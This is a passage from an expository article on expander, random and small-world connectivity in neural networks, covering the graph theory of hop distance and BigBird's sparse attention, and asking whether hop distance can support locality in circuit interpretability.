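# Expander and random sparse connectivity in neural networks, and whether hop distance can ground locality

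## Networks as graphs: units, connections and hops

In a sparsely connected neural network, each unit takes input from only a few others. The usual alternative is a dense network, which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so the number of connections grows with the product of the two layer sizes. Some designers place sparse connections at random, route them through a few hubs, or arrange them as an expander, a sparse graph in which every sizeable group of nodes has many edges leading out of it. A signal in such a network can still pass from any unit to any other in a few steps.

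These designs come from the search for more efficient networks, but they also matter to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers commonly explain a behaviour by pointing to a small part of the network. It would be convenient to define such a part as a group of units separated by few connections. Whether this definition works depends on what counts as a unit and a connection, and the transformer, the architecture used in current language models, can be divided into units and connections in several ways.

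### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A linear layer turns a list of n numbers, x, into a list of m numbers, y, by the rule y = Wx + b. The weight W_ij sets how strongly input j affects output i, and b adds a constant to each output. When all n × m weights are nonzero, the layer is dense, so every output depends on every input. Setting a weight to zero removes the connection between one input and one output. Two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them form a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the numbers passed from the first layer to the second are the activations of its neurons.

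A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each token position. The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention carries information between positions. An attention layer uses separate linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The score for positions i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the key's dimension. The softmax function turns all the scores for i into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at i is the average of the values under these weights. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Models that generate text add a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that later tokens get zero weight. Position i "attends to" position j when j's value may enter the average. Each layer runs several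 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a survey of transformer variants, identify attention as the bottleneck for long sequences.

Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model first assigns to the token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. A later layer takes a linear projection of that sum as its input, so an early contribution stays available until another layer cancels it.

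### Four graphs from one transformer

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join pairs of them, and in a directed graph each edge points one way. The same transformer can be represented by different graphs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat choosing the graph as a step in the research, which includes deciding whether the nodes are heads and MLPs, single neurons, or separate copies of each at every token position. The edges must be faithful to the computation, but more than one graph meets that requirement, and at least four are common.

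The attention graph has token positions as its nodes. An edge runs from j to i if i may attend to j, so edges point in the direction information moves. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention. Full attention gives the complete directed graph, as *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) notes, and sparse attention keeps only some of each position's edges. When the attention pattern is preset, the graph is defined before training begins.

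The nodes of the weight graph are neurons and the individual coordinates ("channels") of the residual stream, and two nodes are connected if the weight between them is nonzero. This graph is not very informative for an ordinary model, because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the graph informative by setting all but the largest weights to zero throughout training. About one weight in a thousand is nonzero in their sparsest models.

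The unrolled graph represents the computation on a particular text. Its nodes are the vectors at each position after each attention step and each MLP step, and its edges are the operations that carry one vector into the next. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a text of 100 tokens and a model of 32 layers with 32 heads each. Nearly all the edges come from attention. Under a causal mask, 100 positions form 5,050 pairs (each position with itself and with every earlier one), so 32 heads contribute 161,600 edges per layer. The final layer adds only a few thousand, because predicting the next token requires that layer's output only at the last position.

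An edge in the influence graph measures how much a change in one unit changes another on a given input. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) builds an influence graph with the same kind of nodes as the unrolled graph and weights each edge by the strength of its causal contribution. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, and uses that component's learned features as nodes. The software package *circuit-tracer* implements this method, computing the direct effect of every active feature and input token on the other features and on the output scores. Because these effects vary in size, the researcher has to choose a threshold below which an edge no longer counts, and any distance in the graph depends on that threshold.

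### Hop distance, diameter and balls

The hop distance from u to v is the smallest number of edges on any path from u to v, or infinity if no path exists. In an undirected graph the distance is the same both ways, but in a directed graph it can differ. Under a causal mask, for example, position 3 reaches position 7 in one hop, but no path leads from 7 back to 3. The diameter is the largest hop distance between any two nodes. A graph whose edges all run forwards therefore has an infinite diameter, so a finite diameter for such a network must be calculated either by ignoring edge directions or by including only the pairs that a path connects.

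The ball of radius r around a unit contains everything within r hops of it. In a directed graph, each unit has two balls, one containing the units it can affect within r hops and the other containing the units that can affect it within r hops. How fast a ball grows depends on how the edges are arranged as well as how many there are. On a large square grid, every node has four neighbours, and a ball of radius 3 holds 25 nodes. In a graph that also has four edges per node but no short cycles, a ball of radius 3 holds 53. Each further hop in that graph reaches three times as many new nodes as the previous hop, until the graph starts to run out of them. On the grid, the size of the ball grows only as the square of the radius.

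In the attention graph, each hop takes one layer. *What Dense Graph Do You Need for Self-Attention?* (2022) states that the number of identical attention layers a model must stack before all tokens have interacted equals the diameter of the graph. If each position may attend to itself and to the 100 positions before it, the first and last positions in a text of 1,001 tokens are ten hops apart, and with nine layers the first token cannot affect the output at the last position. Lin and colleagues compare layer types by the same measure, the longest path a signal must take between two positions. This path grows in proportion to the length of the text in a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another, and stays constant under full self-attention.

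### One pair of units, four answers

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit small enough to work through by hand. Their model, trained on Python code, has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the MLP of layer 0, one neuron detects opening quotes by being positive on both kinds, and a second classifies them by being positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head therefore attends from the final position to the opening quote and brings back the sign that identifies its kind.

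The distance between the classifier neuron at the opening quote and the value that the head delivers at the final position depends on the graph. The attention graph represents only their positions, and the later position may attend to the earlier one, so the distance is one hop. In the weight graph the distance is two hops, because the neuron has a nonzero weight into a residual channel and that channel has a nonzero weight into the head's value.

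In the unrolled graph, the hop distance is 19. After the MLP of layer 0, the signal passes through an attention step and an MLP step in each of layers 1 to 9, and then the attention step of layer 10 moves it to the final position. The residual stream carries the signal unchanged on this route, but every step still counts as an edge. No shorter path exists, because every edge advances the computation by exactly one step. Any two nodes are therefore either unreachable from each other or separated by their difference in depth, so hop distance here measures only depth.

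In an influence graph of direct effects, the distance is again one, because flipping the neuron's sign changes the delivered value without going through another unit. That edge depends on the text. If the final position put almost no attention weight on the quote, the effect would fall below any sensible threshold and the edge would disappear, even with the same mask and weights.

| Graph | The two units appear as | Hops |
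|---|---|---|
| Attention graph | two token positions | 1 |
| Weight graph | a neuron and a value channel | 2 |
| Unrolled graph | a vector after layer 0 and a vector within layer 10 | 19 |
| Influence graph | a neuron and the value it changes | 1, on texts where the head attends to the quote |

### Short distances in a dense transformer

The string example comes from an unusually sparse model. In an ordinary transformer, distances are at least as short, and short for almost every pair. Lin and colleagues describe the standard architecture as a network on a complete directed graph of tokens, so any two positions are one attention edge apart. A causal mask removes half the directions, but every earlier position still reaches every later one in one hop.

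The residual stream has the same effect across depth. Each layer's input is a linear projection of a sum, so multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives a direct linear connection between the two, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these connections virtual weights, and circuit researchers usually include them in their graphs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting graph for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Every head and MLP receives edges from all components in earlier layers, each MLP also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from every component. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in total. Every component is one hop from every component in a later layer, and only heads in the same layer have no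 edge between them.

Giving each component a separate copy at every token position makes the graph much larger but its paths only slightly longer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one set of prompts, and about 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B. Within a single position, an earlier component still feeds a later one directly. An MLP at one position can reach an MLP in a later layer at a later position in two hops, through an attention head.

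So the layer-0 neuron and the layer-10 head of the string example, 19 steps apart in the unrolled graph, would be neighbours in such a graph, though both graphs describe the same computation. Conmy and colleagues note more generally that the choice of connectivity defines which interactions count as direct and which as mediated. An edge also shows only that one component could affect another. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head works on a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or tens of thousands, and that two heads can easily use disjoint subspaces and not interact. Hop distance does not distinguish such a pair from one in which one head depends heavily on the other.

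### Circuits and the locality assumption

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), following earlier work, defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. Conmy and colleagues search for circuits by testing edges one at a time. They replace the value an edge carries with its value on an altered prompt, and remove the edge permanently if the model's output hardly changes. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number larger than 17, the procedure kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Work of this kind relies on a locality assumption, that a unit's behaviour can be explained from a small part of the network. Kervadec and colleagues call sparsity a prerequisite for meaningful circuit analysis. Chen and colleagues dispute a stricter assumption that they find in much of the literature, that each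 function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

A small part of a network, such as 68 edges out of 32,000, need not be near the unit being explained. The word "locality" suggests that an explanation can stop at some distance from the unit because whatever lies further away hardly matters. That requires a measure of distance under which most of the network is far away. Hop distance is the obvious candidate, but in a dense transformer nearly everything upstream of a unit may be within two hops, and expander and random wiring are meant to keep paths short even where connections are few. The question is whether hop distance between internal units can support the locality assumption in networks like these and, if not, what other measure of nearness could.

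## Expanders: sparse graphs in which everything is near

In an expander, each additional hop multiplies the size of the ball around a node by at least a fixed factor until the ball contains half the graph. Mathematicians define expansion by counting the edges that leave a set of nodes and can estimate it from the eigenvalues of a matrix. The standard definitions assume that edges run both ways and that the graph is d-regular, meaning every node has d edges.

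### Counting the edges that leave a set

Hoory, Linial and Wigderson (2006), in *Expander Graphs and Their Applications*, define the edge expansion of a graph G with n nodes as

h(G) = min e(S)/|S|, over all nonempty sets S of at most n/2 nodes,

where |S| is the number of nodes in S and e(S) is the number of edges from S to the rest of the graph. A sequence of ever larger d-regular graphs is a family of expanders if h stays above the same positive number for all of them. The definition needs a family because h is positive for any single connected graph.

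Vertex expansion replaces e(S) with the number of nodes outside S that have a neighbour in S. Each of these nodes has between 1 and d edges to S, so the vertex expansion lies between h/d and h. A ball that holds at most half the nodes therefore grows by a factor of at least 1 + h/d with the next hop, and it passes half the graph within a number of hops proportional to log n. Two balls that each hold more than half the nodes must overlap, so the diameter is also at most proportional to log n.

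Checking every set S is impractical, and computing h exactly is co-NP-hard. Eigenvalues are much easier to compute. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, and each entry is the number of edges between two nodes. Its eigenvalues are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, and λ₁ = d in a d-regular graph. The spectral gap is d − λ₂. Cheeger's inequality, in its version for graphs, relates the gap to the expansion:

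(d − λ₂)/2 ≤ h(G) ≤ √(2d(d − λ₂)).

If the gap is large, many edges leave every set of up to half the nodes, and if it is small, at least one such set has few edges leaving it. To see why, we can label the nodes in one half of a graph +1 and those in the other half −1. Multiplying by A replaces each node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If few edges cross between the halves, almost every node has the same label as all its neighbours, so the multiplication scales the pattern by nearly d, and the matrix has a second eigenvalue close to d. In an expander, too many edges cross between any two halves for this to happen. Because the gap takes little computation to check, Kalra, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance*, use an eigenvalue criterion to decide how far to prune a layer of neurons.

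The expander mixing lemma covers the edges between any two sets, S and T. Let λ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than λ₁. Then

|e(S, T) − d|S||T|/n| ≤ λ√(|S||T|),

where e(S, T) is the number of edges from S to T, counting an edge twice if both its ends lie in both sets. The term d|S||T|/n is the number of edges one would expect if the graph's edges were random. A small λ therefore means that the edges are spread almost as evenly as random ones. Take a million nodes with d = 100 and λ = 20. If no edge joined S to T, the lemma would require √(|S||T|) to be at most λn/d, or 200,000. Any two sets of more than 200,000 nodes each must therefore have an edge between them, even though each node is adjacent to only one node in ten thousand.

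### Ramanujan graphs and random graphs

At a fixed degree, the gap cannot be arbitrarily large. A short calculation gives a first limit. Each diagonal entry of A² counts the two-step walks that leave a node and come straight back, and there are at least d of these. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of those entries, so they total at least nd. The first eigenvalue contributes only d², which leaves the other n − 1 to supply the rest, and at least one of them must have an absolute value of nearly √d or more. The Alon–Boppana theorem strengthens this to

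λ ≥ 2√(d − 1) − o(1),

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The number 2√(d − 1) comes from the infinite tree in which every node has d neighbours, since the spectrum of that tree runs from −2√(d − 1) to 2√(d − 1).

A Ramanujan graph meets the limit. *Cutoff on All Ramanujan Graphs* (Lubetzky and Peres, 2015) defines it in the usual way, as a connected d-regular graph, with d at least 3, in which every eigenvalue is either ±d or has absolute value at most 2√(d − 1). The eigenvalue −d occurs only in bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. For d = 8, every eigenvalue other than ±8 has absolute value at most 5.29, so the gap is at least 2.71 and h is at least 1.35.

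For decades, it was not known whether such graphs exist for every degree. Lubotzky, Phillips and Sarnak, and independently Margulis, built infinite families for degrees one greater than a prime. The nodes of their graphs are the elements of a finite group, and edges connect each element to its products with a few chosen elements. Later algebraic constructions extended the method to degrees one greater than a prime power. Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava then proved that bipartite Ramanujan graphs exist for every degree from 3 upwards, by studying the average characteristic polynomial of a family of graphs instead of constructing one from a group. A sparse layer between two sets of neurons is also a bipartite graph. In *Ramanujan Bipartite Graph Products for Efficient Block Sparse Neural Networks* (2020), Vooturi, Varma and Kothapalli build such layers from small Ramanujan graphs.

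Random graphs come very close to the limit without any algebra. Alon conjectured, and Friedman proved, that a random d-regular graph is almost Ramanujan. For any fixed tolerance, the probability that its nontrivial eigenvalues stay within 2√(d − 1) plus that tolerance tends to one as the graph grows. Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024), in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs*, calculated how often the eigenvalues stay within the limit with no tolerance added. After dividing every eigenvalue by √(d − 1), which makes the limit 2 for all degrees, they show that λ₂ fluctuates around 2 by about n^(−2/3), following a known distribution from random matrix theory. About 83% of that distribution lies below the limit. The most negative eigenvalue behaves the same way and becomes independent of λ₂ as the graph grows, so about 69% of large random regular graphs are Ramanujan.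 This also proved that non-bipartite Ramanujan graphs exist for every degree from 3 upwards. With a million nodes, n^(−2/3) is one ten-thousandth, so a random graph that exceeds the limit usually does so by a negligible amount. For a network designer, random wiring with equal degrees is therefore nearly as good as the best possible wiring.

### A million nodes

Margulis published the first explicit expander in 1973. Its nodes form a square array. With a side of 1,000, it has the same million nodes as a grid of that size, but the node at (x, y) has edges to (x + y, y), (x − y, y), (x, y + x) and (x, y − x), with coordinates wrapping around at 1,000. Four more edges lead to positions shifted by one from these, so each node has degree 8. Most edges cross a large part of the array.

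On the ordinary grid, the mean distance between two nodes is about 667 hops, a third of the side length for each of the two directions. Adding edges does not by itself shorten this distance much. Connecting each node to its diagonal neighbours as well raises its degree to 8, but the mean distance is still about 467 hops.

In any 8-regular graph, a node has at most 8 neighbours, 56 nodes at distance two, and seven times as many at each further hop. At most 156,865 nodes lie within six hops, so in a graph of a million nodes at least 84% are seven or more hops away, and the mean distance is at least 6.8. Ramanujan graphs and random regular graphs come close to this minimum, with a typical distance near log₇ n, or 7.1 for a million nodes. Distances in Margulis's array are also proportional to log n, but with a larger constant.

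### Almost every node is equally far away

The distances in an expander are also nearly all the same. Lubetzky and Peres cite a result of Alon and Milman that in any family of expanders, the share of nodes whose distance from a given node differs from a typical value by more than r hops falls exponentially with r, however large the graph is. For d-regular Ramanujan graphs with n nodes, Lubetzky and Peres found that this typical value is about log_(d−1) n, the smallest value around which the distances in a d-regular graph could concentrate. From every node, the distances to all but a vanishing share of the others are within 3 log_(d−1)(log n) hops of that value.

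Their proof follows a random walk that never reverses its last step. A t-step walk has d(d − 1)^(t−1) possible routes, so it cannot spread over the whole graph much before step log_(d−1) n. On a Ramanujan graph, it is spread almost evenly soon after that. Since a walk of t steps ends at most t hops from its start, almost all nodes must lie within little more than log_(d−1) n hops of the start. The result also holds for random regular graphs, with somewhat looser bounds. A few pairs of nodes lie further apart. The diameter of a Ramanujan graph is at most about twice the typical distance, and in one infinite family it is at least four thirds of that distance.

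The theorem describes very large graphs. For a million nodes and d = 8, its window runs from 3 to 11 hops, which rules out very little. A rough calculation is more informative for a random graph of that size. The share of nodes outside a ball is about e^(−B/n), where B is the number of nodes the ball would hold in a tree. By this estimate, a ball holds 2% of the nodes at a radius of 5, 15% at 6, 67% at 7 and 99.95% at 8. A ball at the centre of the grid needs a radius of 100 to hold 2% of the nodes and about 600 to hold two thirds.

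This makes it hard to base a locality assumption on hop distance. On the grid, a researcher can extend an explanation outwards gradually and check whether more distant nodes matter less. On the expander, increasing the radius from five to eight takes the explanation from including almost no nodes to including nearly all of them. Most of the nodes outside radius five are only two or three hops beyond it, so hop distance hardly distinguishes one from another.

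### No small cuts and no faithful map

Another way to isolate part of a graph is to remove a small set of nodes that separates it from the rest. On the grid, removing one column of 1,000 nodes leaves two unconnected halves. In an 8-regular Ramanujan graph, any 1,000 nodes have at most 8,000 edges. If removing them cuts off part of the graph, every edge leaving that part must lead to a removed node. There are at least 1.35 such edges per node in the part, so all the parts cut off from the main body contain fewer than 6,000 nodes in total. Splitting the million nodes into two equal parts would require removing at least 78,000. Some methods, such as those based on nested Markov blankets, summarise the far side of a network through a small boundary, and in this graph there are few places for such a boundary.

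Graphs that fit into a space of few dimensions typically have small separators. In *The geometry of graphs and some of its algorithmic applications*, Linial, London and Rabinovich (1995) show that if a graph's hop distances exactly match distances in a k-dimensional space, then removing about k·n^(1−1/k) nodes is enough to split it into parts that each hold at most a fixed fraction of the nodes. They measure how badly other graphs fit by the distortion of an embedding, which assigns each node a point in space. The distortion is at most c if, after scaling, the distance between any two points is no more than their hop distance and no less than that hop distance divided by c. A grid drawn on a plane has a distortion of √2, because a diagonal line is shorter than the path along the edges. For expanders of fixed degree, Linial and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least proportional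 to log n in Euclidean space of any dimension. Bourgain had already shown that any n points with given distances between them can be embedded with distortion of order log n, so expanders are the worst case up to a constant factor.

They prove the bound by comparing the graph's distances with its cuts. For Euclidean space, the spectral gap gives a shorter argument. However the nodes are placed, the squared edge lengths add up to at least d − λ₂ times the sum of the nodes' squared distances from their common centre. If neighbours are at most one unit apart, the mean squared distance over all pairs is therefore at most d/(d − λ₂). For an 8-regular Ramanujan graph this limit is 2.95, or a separation of about 1.7 units. With a million nodes the mean hop distance is at least 6.8, so some pairs must be placed about four times too close together. The mismatch grows with the graph, because hop distance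 increases with log n while the limit of 1.7 units stays fixed. No spatial arrangement of a large expander's units can therefore make distance in space match hop distance.

### Short paths without expansion

A graph can have a small diameter without being an expander. In a star, one hub has an edge to every other node, so no two nodes are more than two hops apart, but removing the hub disconnects all the others. Edge expansion does not reflect this weakness. A star has h = 1 because each outer node has its own edge to the hub, and edge expansion counts these edges separately even though they all end at the same node. Vertex expansion does reflect the weakness, because a set of half the outer nodes has only one neighbour outside it. The definition of an expander family still excludes stars, because the hub's degree grows with n. A global token, a position that attends to all others and that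 all others attend to, adds a star to an attention graph.

In a complete binary tree, no node has degree above three. A tree with 20 levels has just over a million nodes and a diameter of 38. Yet cutting a single edge below the root detaches almost half of the nodes, so every signal between the two halves must pass through the root. The infinite regular tree of degree d, by contrast, expands better than any finite graph of the same degree, since any finite set of its nodes has at least d − 2 outgoing edges per node. A finite tree loses this property because its branches end in leaves, which have no edges leading further out and make up about half the nodes of a binary tree.

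In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced a model that ranges from a lattice to a random graph. It starts with a ring in which each node has edges to its nearest few neighbours on either side. It then moves one end of each edge to a random node with probability p. At p = 0 the graph is a lattice, and at p = 1 it is close to random. In a ring of a million nodes with four neighbours on each side, the mean distance is 62,500 hops, and edges join 64% of the pairs of neighbours of any node. Setting p to 1% turns about 40,000 of the four million edges into long-range links. This reduces the mean distance to a few tens of hops but lowers the share of joined pairs only to about 62%. Such a graph is called a small world because it combines short paths with dense local clusters.

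| Graph on about a million nodes | Mean distance in hops | Nodes to remove to leave two equal, unconnected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 667 | 1,000 |
| Star | 2 | 1 |
| Binary tree | 34 | 1 |
| Small-world ring, p = 1% | a few tens | at most about 20,000 |
| 8-regular Ramanujan graph | about 7 | at least 78,000 |

The small-world ring lies between the grid and the Ramanujan graph on both measures. It is hard to cut in half because about half of its long links cross between any two opposite arcs. But it is not strictly an expander at a fixed p below 1. As the ring grows, chance leaves longer stretches without any long link, and only the few edges at the two ends connect such a stretch to the rest. These stretches lengthen only in proportion to log n, so they are small even in a very large ring.

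## BigBird: window, random and global attention

BigBird is a transformer for long texts in which each position attends to its neighbours, a few positions chosen at random, and a small set of global tokens. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh et al., 2020) describes the choice of these connections as a problem of graph sparsification, which means removing most edges of the complete attention graph while keeping the properties that matter. At the time, full attention limited models such as BERT (2018) to about 512 tokens on common hardware, while BigBird could read 4,096.

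BigBird had several forerunners. The Sparse Transformer of 2019 alternated between layers in which each token attended to its w nearest neighbours and layers in which it attended to one token in every w. When w is near √n, where n is the sequence length, two layers connect every pair of positions, and each layer computes about n√n scores. Longformer, from early 2020, combined a sliding window with a few global tokens. The Extended Transformer Construction (ETC) appeared at about the same time and used global tokens to represent document structure. BigBird builds directly on ETC and adds random links.

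### The attention rule

BigBird computes attention in the usual way but restricts it to a chosen set of keys. If N(i) is the set of positions that position i may attend to, the output at i is

ATTN(X)ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ σ(Qₕ(xᵢ) Kₕ(X_N(i))ᵀ) Vₕ(X_N(i)),

where h runs over the heads, Q, K and V compute queries, keys and values, σ is the softmax, and X_N(i) contains only the vectors at the positions in N(i). If N(i) contains every position, the formula gives full attention. BigBird is mainly an encoder, which reads a whole text at once without a causal mask, so N(i) may include later positions as well as earlier ones. Models that generate text need patterns that only look backwards.

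Three rules determine N(i). Under the window rule, i attends to the positions from i − w/2 to i + w/2. Under the random rule, i attends to r positions drawn at random, which need not attend to i in return. Under the global rule, g tokens attend to every position and every position attends to them.

The global tokens come in two versions. The internal version (ITC) makes some of the text's own tokens global, for example the first 128, which contain the question in a question-answering task. The extended version (ETC, named after BigBird's predecessor) adds global tokens that are not part of the text. For one set of questions about several paragraphs, the extended model had one global token for each question token, paragraph and sentence, up to 256 in all.

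### Blocks of tokens

Graphics processors load memory in contiguous runs, so fetching single keys from scattered places is slow. BigBird therefore divides the text into blocks of b neighbouring tokens and applies its attention rules to whole blocks. In the base-sized internal version, b is 64, so a text of 4,096 tokens has 64 blocks. Each query block attends to its own block, the block on either side, three random blocks and two global blocks. To compute the window, the program makes three copies of the list of key blocks, shifts two of them by one block in opposite directions, and multiplies all three by the query blocks as ordinary dense matrices. Only the random blocks need the slower lookup.

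An ordinary query therefore attends to at most 8 × 64 = 512 keys, an eighth of the text. Including the 128 global tokens, which attend to the whole text, each head computes about 2.6 million scores per layer, compared with 16.8 million under full attention.

The blocks also make the graph less random. If each token drew 192 random keys independently, two hops along those links would reach about 99.99% of the text. With blocks, the 192 keys come in three runs of 64, and two hops reach at most 29 of the 64 blocks, even counting the window links.

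### The small-world argument

Zaheer and colleagues want the graph to have short average paths and some notion of locality. For short paths, they use the Erdős–Rényi random graph, which includes each possible edge independently with the same probability. With roughly n edges, up to logarithmic factors, it has the short paths and large spectral gap of the random regular graphs described earlier. They take this as an informal sign that information can flow quickly between any two tokens.

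BigBird uses a window because locality is a property of the data. Much of what a model needs to know about a word is in the words next to it, and earlier studies of attention had found that links between neighbours matter a great deal. A purely random graph has almost no local clusters, so BigBird's window and random links follow the small-world model of Watts and Strogatz instead. Unlike that model, BigBird adds random edges without removing any lattice edges, because deleting scattered edges would be inefficient on the hardware.

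We can use the block sizes above to count the hops between positions under each combination. The figures for window plus random links rely on the same rough estimate used earlier for random graphs.

| Links in use | Keys per ordinary query | Blocks within two hops | Hops to the furthest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 192 | 5 of 64 | 63 |
| Window and random | 384 | at most 29 of 64 | about 4 |
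| Window and global | 320 | all | 2 |
| Window, random and global | 512 | all | 2 |

Window attention alone spreads information too slowly for the 12-layer base model, because a token at one end of the text can affect only the nearest 12 blocks. Random links solve this problem. So does a single global token, which links to every position and so puts any two within two hops, whatever the length of the text.

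Once there is a global token, random links can only shorten some distances from two hops to one. With these block sizes, they lower an ordinary position's mean distance to other positions from about 1.92 hops to about 1.88. The small-world argument therefore explains why random links help a model that has only a window, but gives little reason to keep them in the complete design.

A better reason for random links might be capacity. Without them, every two-hop route between distant blocks passes through one of the 128 global tokens, which hold only 1/32 of the numbers in a layer. Random links add routes that bypass the global tokens, but hop counts don't measure this difference. In *BioBigBird*, Balaji, Kumar S and colleagues (2026) still use all three kinds of link in a 4,096-token model for biomedical text, but they remark that a model with many global tokens may not need random links, because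 it already has many short paths.

### What the experiments compare

Zaheer and colleagues tested the parts of the pattern on texts of 512 tokens, which are short enough to run full attention for comparison. They measured accuracy at filling in hidden words and performance on SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

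| Pattern | Hidden words | SQuAD | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (BERT-base) | 64.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Random | 60.1 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Window | 58.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Random and window | 62.7 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

Random links alone did better than the window alone on all three measures, and adding them to the window gained 4.4, 8.7 and 7.4 points, which fits the small-world argument. The combination still fell short of full attention, so the designers added global tokens. But the table cannot show whether random links still help once global tokens are present, because it has no row for the complete pattern or for a window with global tokens and no random links.

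The results on longer texts do not settle this. On the development sets of three question-answering tasks, both versions of BigBird beat Longformer at the same model size. On TriviaQA, the internal version scored 79.5, the extended version 78.7 and Longformer 75.2. The larger models submitted for the hidden test sets were all of the extended type. They beat Longformer by 84.5 to 77.3 on TriviaQA, but by only 0.4 points on the other two tasks.

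According to the hyperparameter tables, all of these extended models used zero random tokens. The model that set new records in question answering therefore used only window and global attention, the same basic graph as Longformer. Zaheer and colleagues attribute the differences from Longformer to relative position encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, and to an additional training objective for the global tokens.

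The two versions of BigBird also differ in position encoding and in the number and placement of their global tokens, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the random links either. At predicting hidden words in long texts, the large internal version, which has random links, scored 1.456 bits per character, compared with 1.358 for Longformer and 1.274 for the extended version (lower is better). At base size, the internal version was slightly ahead of Longformer, with 1.678 against 1.705. These results are compatible with random links being useful, useless or mildly harmful alongside global tokens.

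Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, tested the parts separately. They took a BERT model trained with full attention and imposed sparse patterns only during fine-tuning. In one experiment, they compared four equally sparse graphs, which linked tokens to their immediate neighbours, along a syntax tree, by similarity of meaning, or at random. Making only the top few layers sparse did little harm under any pattern. When more layers were sparse, the neighbour pattern performed best and the random one was most often the worst.

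With about two links per token, the random graphs split into an average of about four components on the shortest texts and nine on MNLI, so the experiment did not test expanders. It did show that shorter paths did not by themselves make a pattern better. On MNLI, the syntax trees had an average diameter of about 5 and the neighbour chains one of about 19, but the two patterns performed similarly. On the other tasks, the chains did better even though the syntax trees again had shorter paths.

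In a second experiment, Brahma and colleagues varied the numbers of global, window and random links in BigBird's own pattern. Removing the window hurt performance most, and global tokens were the next most important. Models with only random links performed close to chance on MNLI and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On MNLI, models without global tokens performed at chance even when they had a window.

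The ranking contradicts the earlier table, in which random links alone beat a window alone. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The texts in *Breaking BERT* average between about 10 and 35 tokens, so a few neighbours cover much of the input. Its models were trained with full attention first and had to adapt to sparse attention afterwards, whereas BigBird used sparse attention in both stages. Brahma and colleagues also left the last layer dense, so the token that gives the final answer could always attend to every position directly. A decisive test, which neither study includes, would train models on long texts with a window and global tokens, once with random links and once without, and keep everything else the same.

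### What a sparse model can represent

A family of networks is a universal approximator if it can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function that turns one sequence of n vectors into another, for a fixed n and a bounded range of inputs. Transformers with full attention have this property. Zaheer and colleagues prove that sparse transformers also have it if their attention graph contains a star, meaning at least one global token.

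The proof first rounds every input to a grid, which leaves only finitely many inputs. The feed-forward layers process one position at a time, so they can produce the right output at a position only if its vector already identifies the whole text. Attention therefore has to compute a contextual mapping, which assigns a unique number to each combination of text and position.

To build it, a fixed projection turns each position's vector into a single number. Position embeddings keep these numbers in separate ranges, so they increase from position 1 to position n, and the hub starts with the largest number of all. The construction then takes the positions in order:

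1. Attention adds to position k's number a large multiple of the difference between the largest and smallest numbers that k can see. The largest is the hub's, which already encodes the positions before k, and the smallest is k's own. The new number therefore encodes everything up to k.
2. Attention then raises the hub's number in the same way. The hub sees every position, and the largest number is now the one at k, so the hub's new number also encodes everything up to k.

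After n rounds the hub's number identifies the entire text, and one more step passes this information to all positions. The argument does not use the window or random links, because the hub's number is still the largest and position k's own number is still the smallest, whatever else position k can attend to. Zaheer and colleagues use expansion to motivate the random links, but their theorem depends on the hub and would hold for a star graph alone, which is not an expander.

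The construction is also far from anything a trained model could do. With ten one-dimensional tokens and a grid of ten steps, the hub's number ends up with about 120 digits, and the construction allows for on the order of 10¹¹ feed-forward layers. It therefore gives no guarantee for a model with 12 layers and limited precision.

In the same year, Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, proved universality under different conditions. They noted that designers chose sparse patterns so that every token could reach every other in several hops, but that nobody had formally justified this rule of thumb. Their theorem covers patterns that repeat over a cycle of layers and requires three things:

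- every token attends to itself;
- the direct links of all the patterns together contain a Hamiltonian path, a chain that visits every token exactly once;
- after some finite number of layers, every token can attend to every other, directly or indirectly.

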